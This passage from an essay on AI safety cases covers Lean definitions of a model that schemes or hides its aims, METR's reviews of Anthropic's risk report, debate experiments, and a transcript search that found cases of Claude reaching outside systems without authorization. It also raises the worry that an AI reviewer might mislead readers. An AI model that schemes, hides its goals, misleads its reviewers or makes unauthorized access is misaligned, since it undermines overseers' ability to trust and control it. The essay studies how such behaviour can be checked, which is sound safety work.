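```lean
def SchemesForPower (m : Model) : Prop :=
  GamesTraining m ∧ SeeksLaterPower m

def SchemesCovertly (m : Model) : Prop :=
  HasMisalignedGoal m ∧ HidesItsAims m
```

In Lean, an author who shows that a model doesn't scheme in the first sense can't apply the result to the second without a proof that connects the two. This requirement catches a common fault in informal arguments, where a word changes meaning between the premise and the conclusion, and it gives critics something specific to reject.

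Formalizing an argument doesn't explain the basic terms its definitions use. `HasMisalignedGoal` is only a name until somebody says how to tell whether a model has such a goal, and a tidy formula can make readers think somebody already has. Most safety arguments probably need only their main definitions and overall structure formalized, with the evidence left in ordinary prose.

### How good are the reviewers?

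METR's reviews are among the most thorough public attempts to check such arguments. In May, METR (2026) published a review of the part of Anthropic's February report on AI automating research and development. Anthropic had argued, partly from a staff survey, that the risk of a resulting catastrophe was very low. METR objected to the survey's small sample and its wording, and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". It also found a gap in the argument, since AI could greatly speed up AI research before fully automating it. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone, but accepted it because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

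Anthropic planned revisions in response, so the review improved the argument. METR reviewed the August edition in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) and again agreed that the risk had been low. But it thought that the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

None of this gives an accuracy rate. If METR correctly identifies a weak argument for a true conclusion, later events may never confirm that METR was right, and the absence of a catastrophe doesn't show that a risk was low. The accuracy of AI reviewers is also hard to measure. Anthropic included a review by Claude in its August report, but if Claim 1 were false, Claude might be able to mislead readers about it. Claude can still point out errors that people then confirm, but its approval is only weak evidence that the report is right.

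In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested debate on questions about a story that the judge couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without the debate. The researchers could check answers against the story, but no such text exists for a dispute about whether a model is scheming.

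Reviewers of a safety case can be tested on the parts that have definite answers. In July, Anthropic had an AI agent search for cybersecurity tests in which Claude could have reached the internet. After scanning about 141,000 transcripts, the company reported three cases of unauthorized access to outside systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the search had missed a set of transcripts that contained a fourth case. Staff discovered the gap in August while gathering material for METR. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found the same four cases and no others as serious.

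A similar test for arguments would be to plant known errors in a safety case, such as a miscounted survey or a premise about the wrong model, and count how many the reviewers find. This would measure only how well they catch the kinds of errors someone has already thought of.
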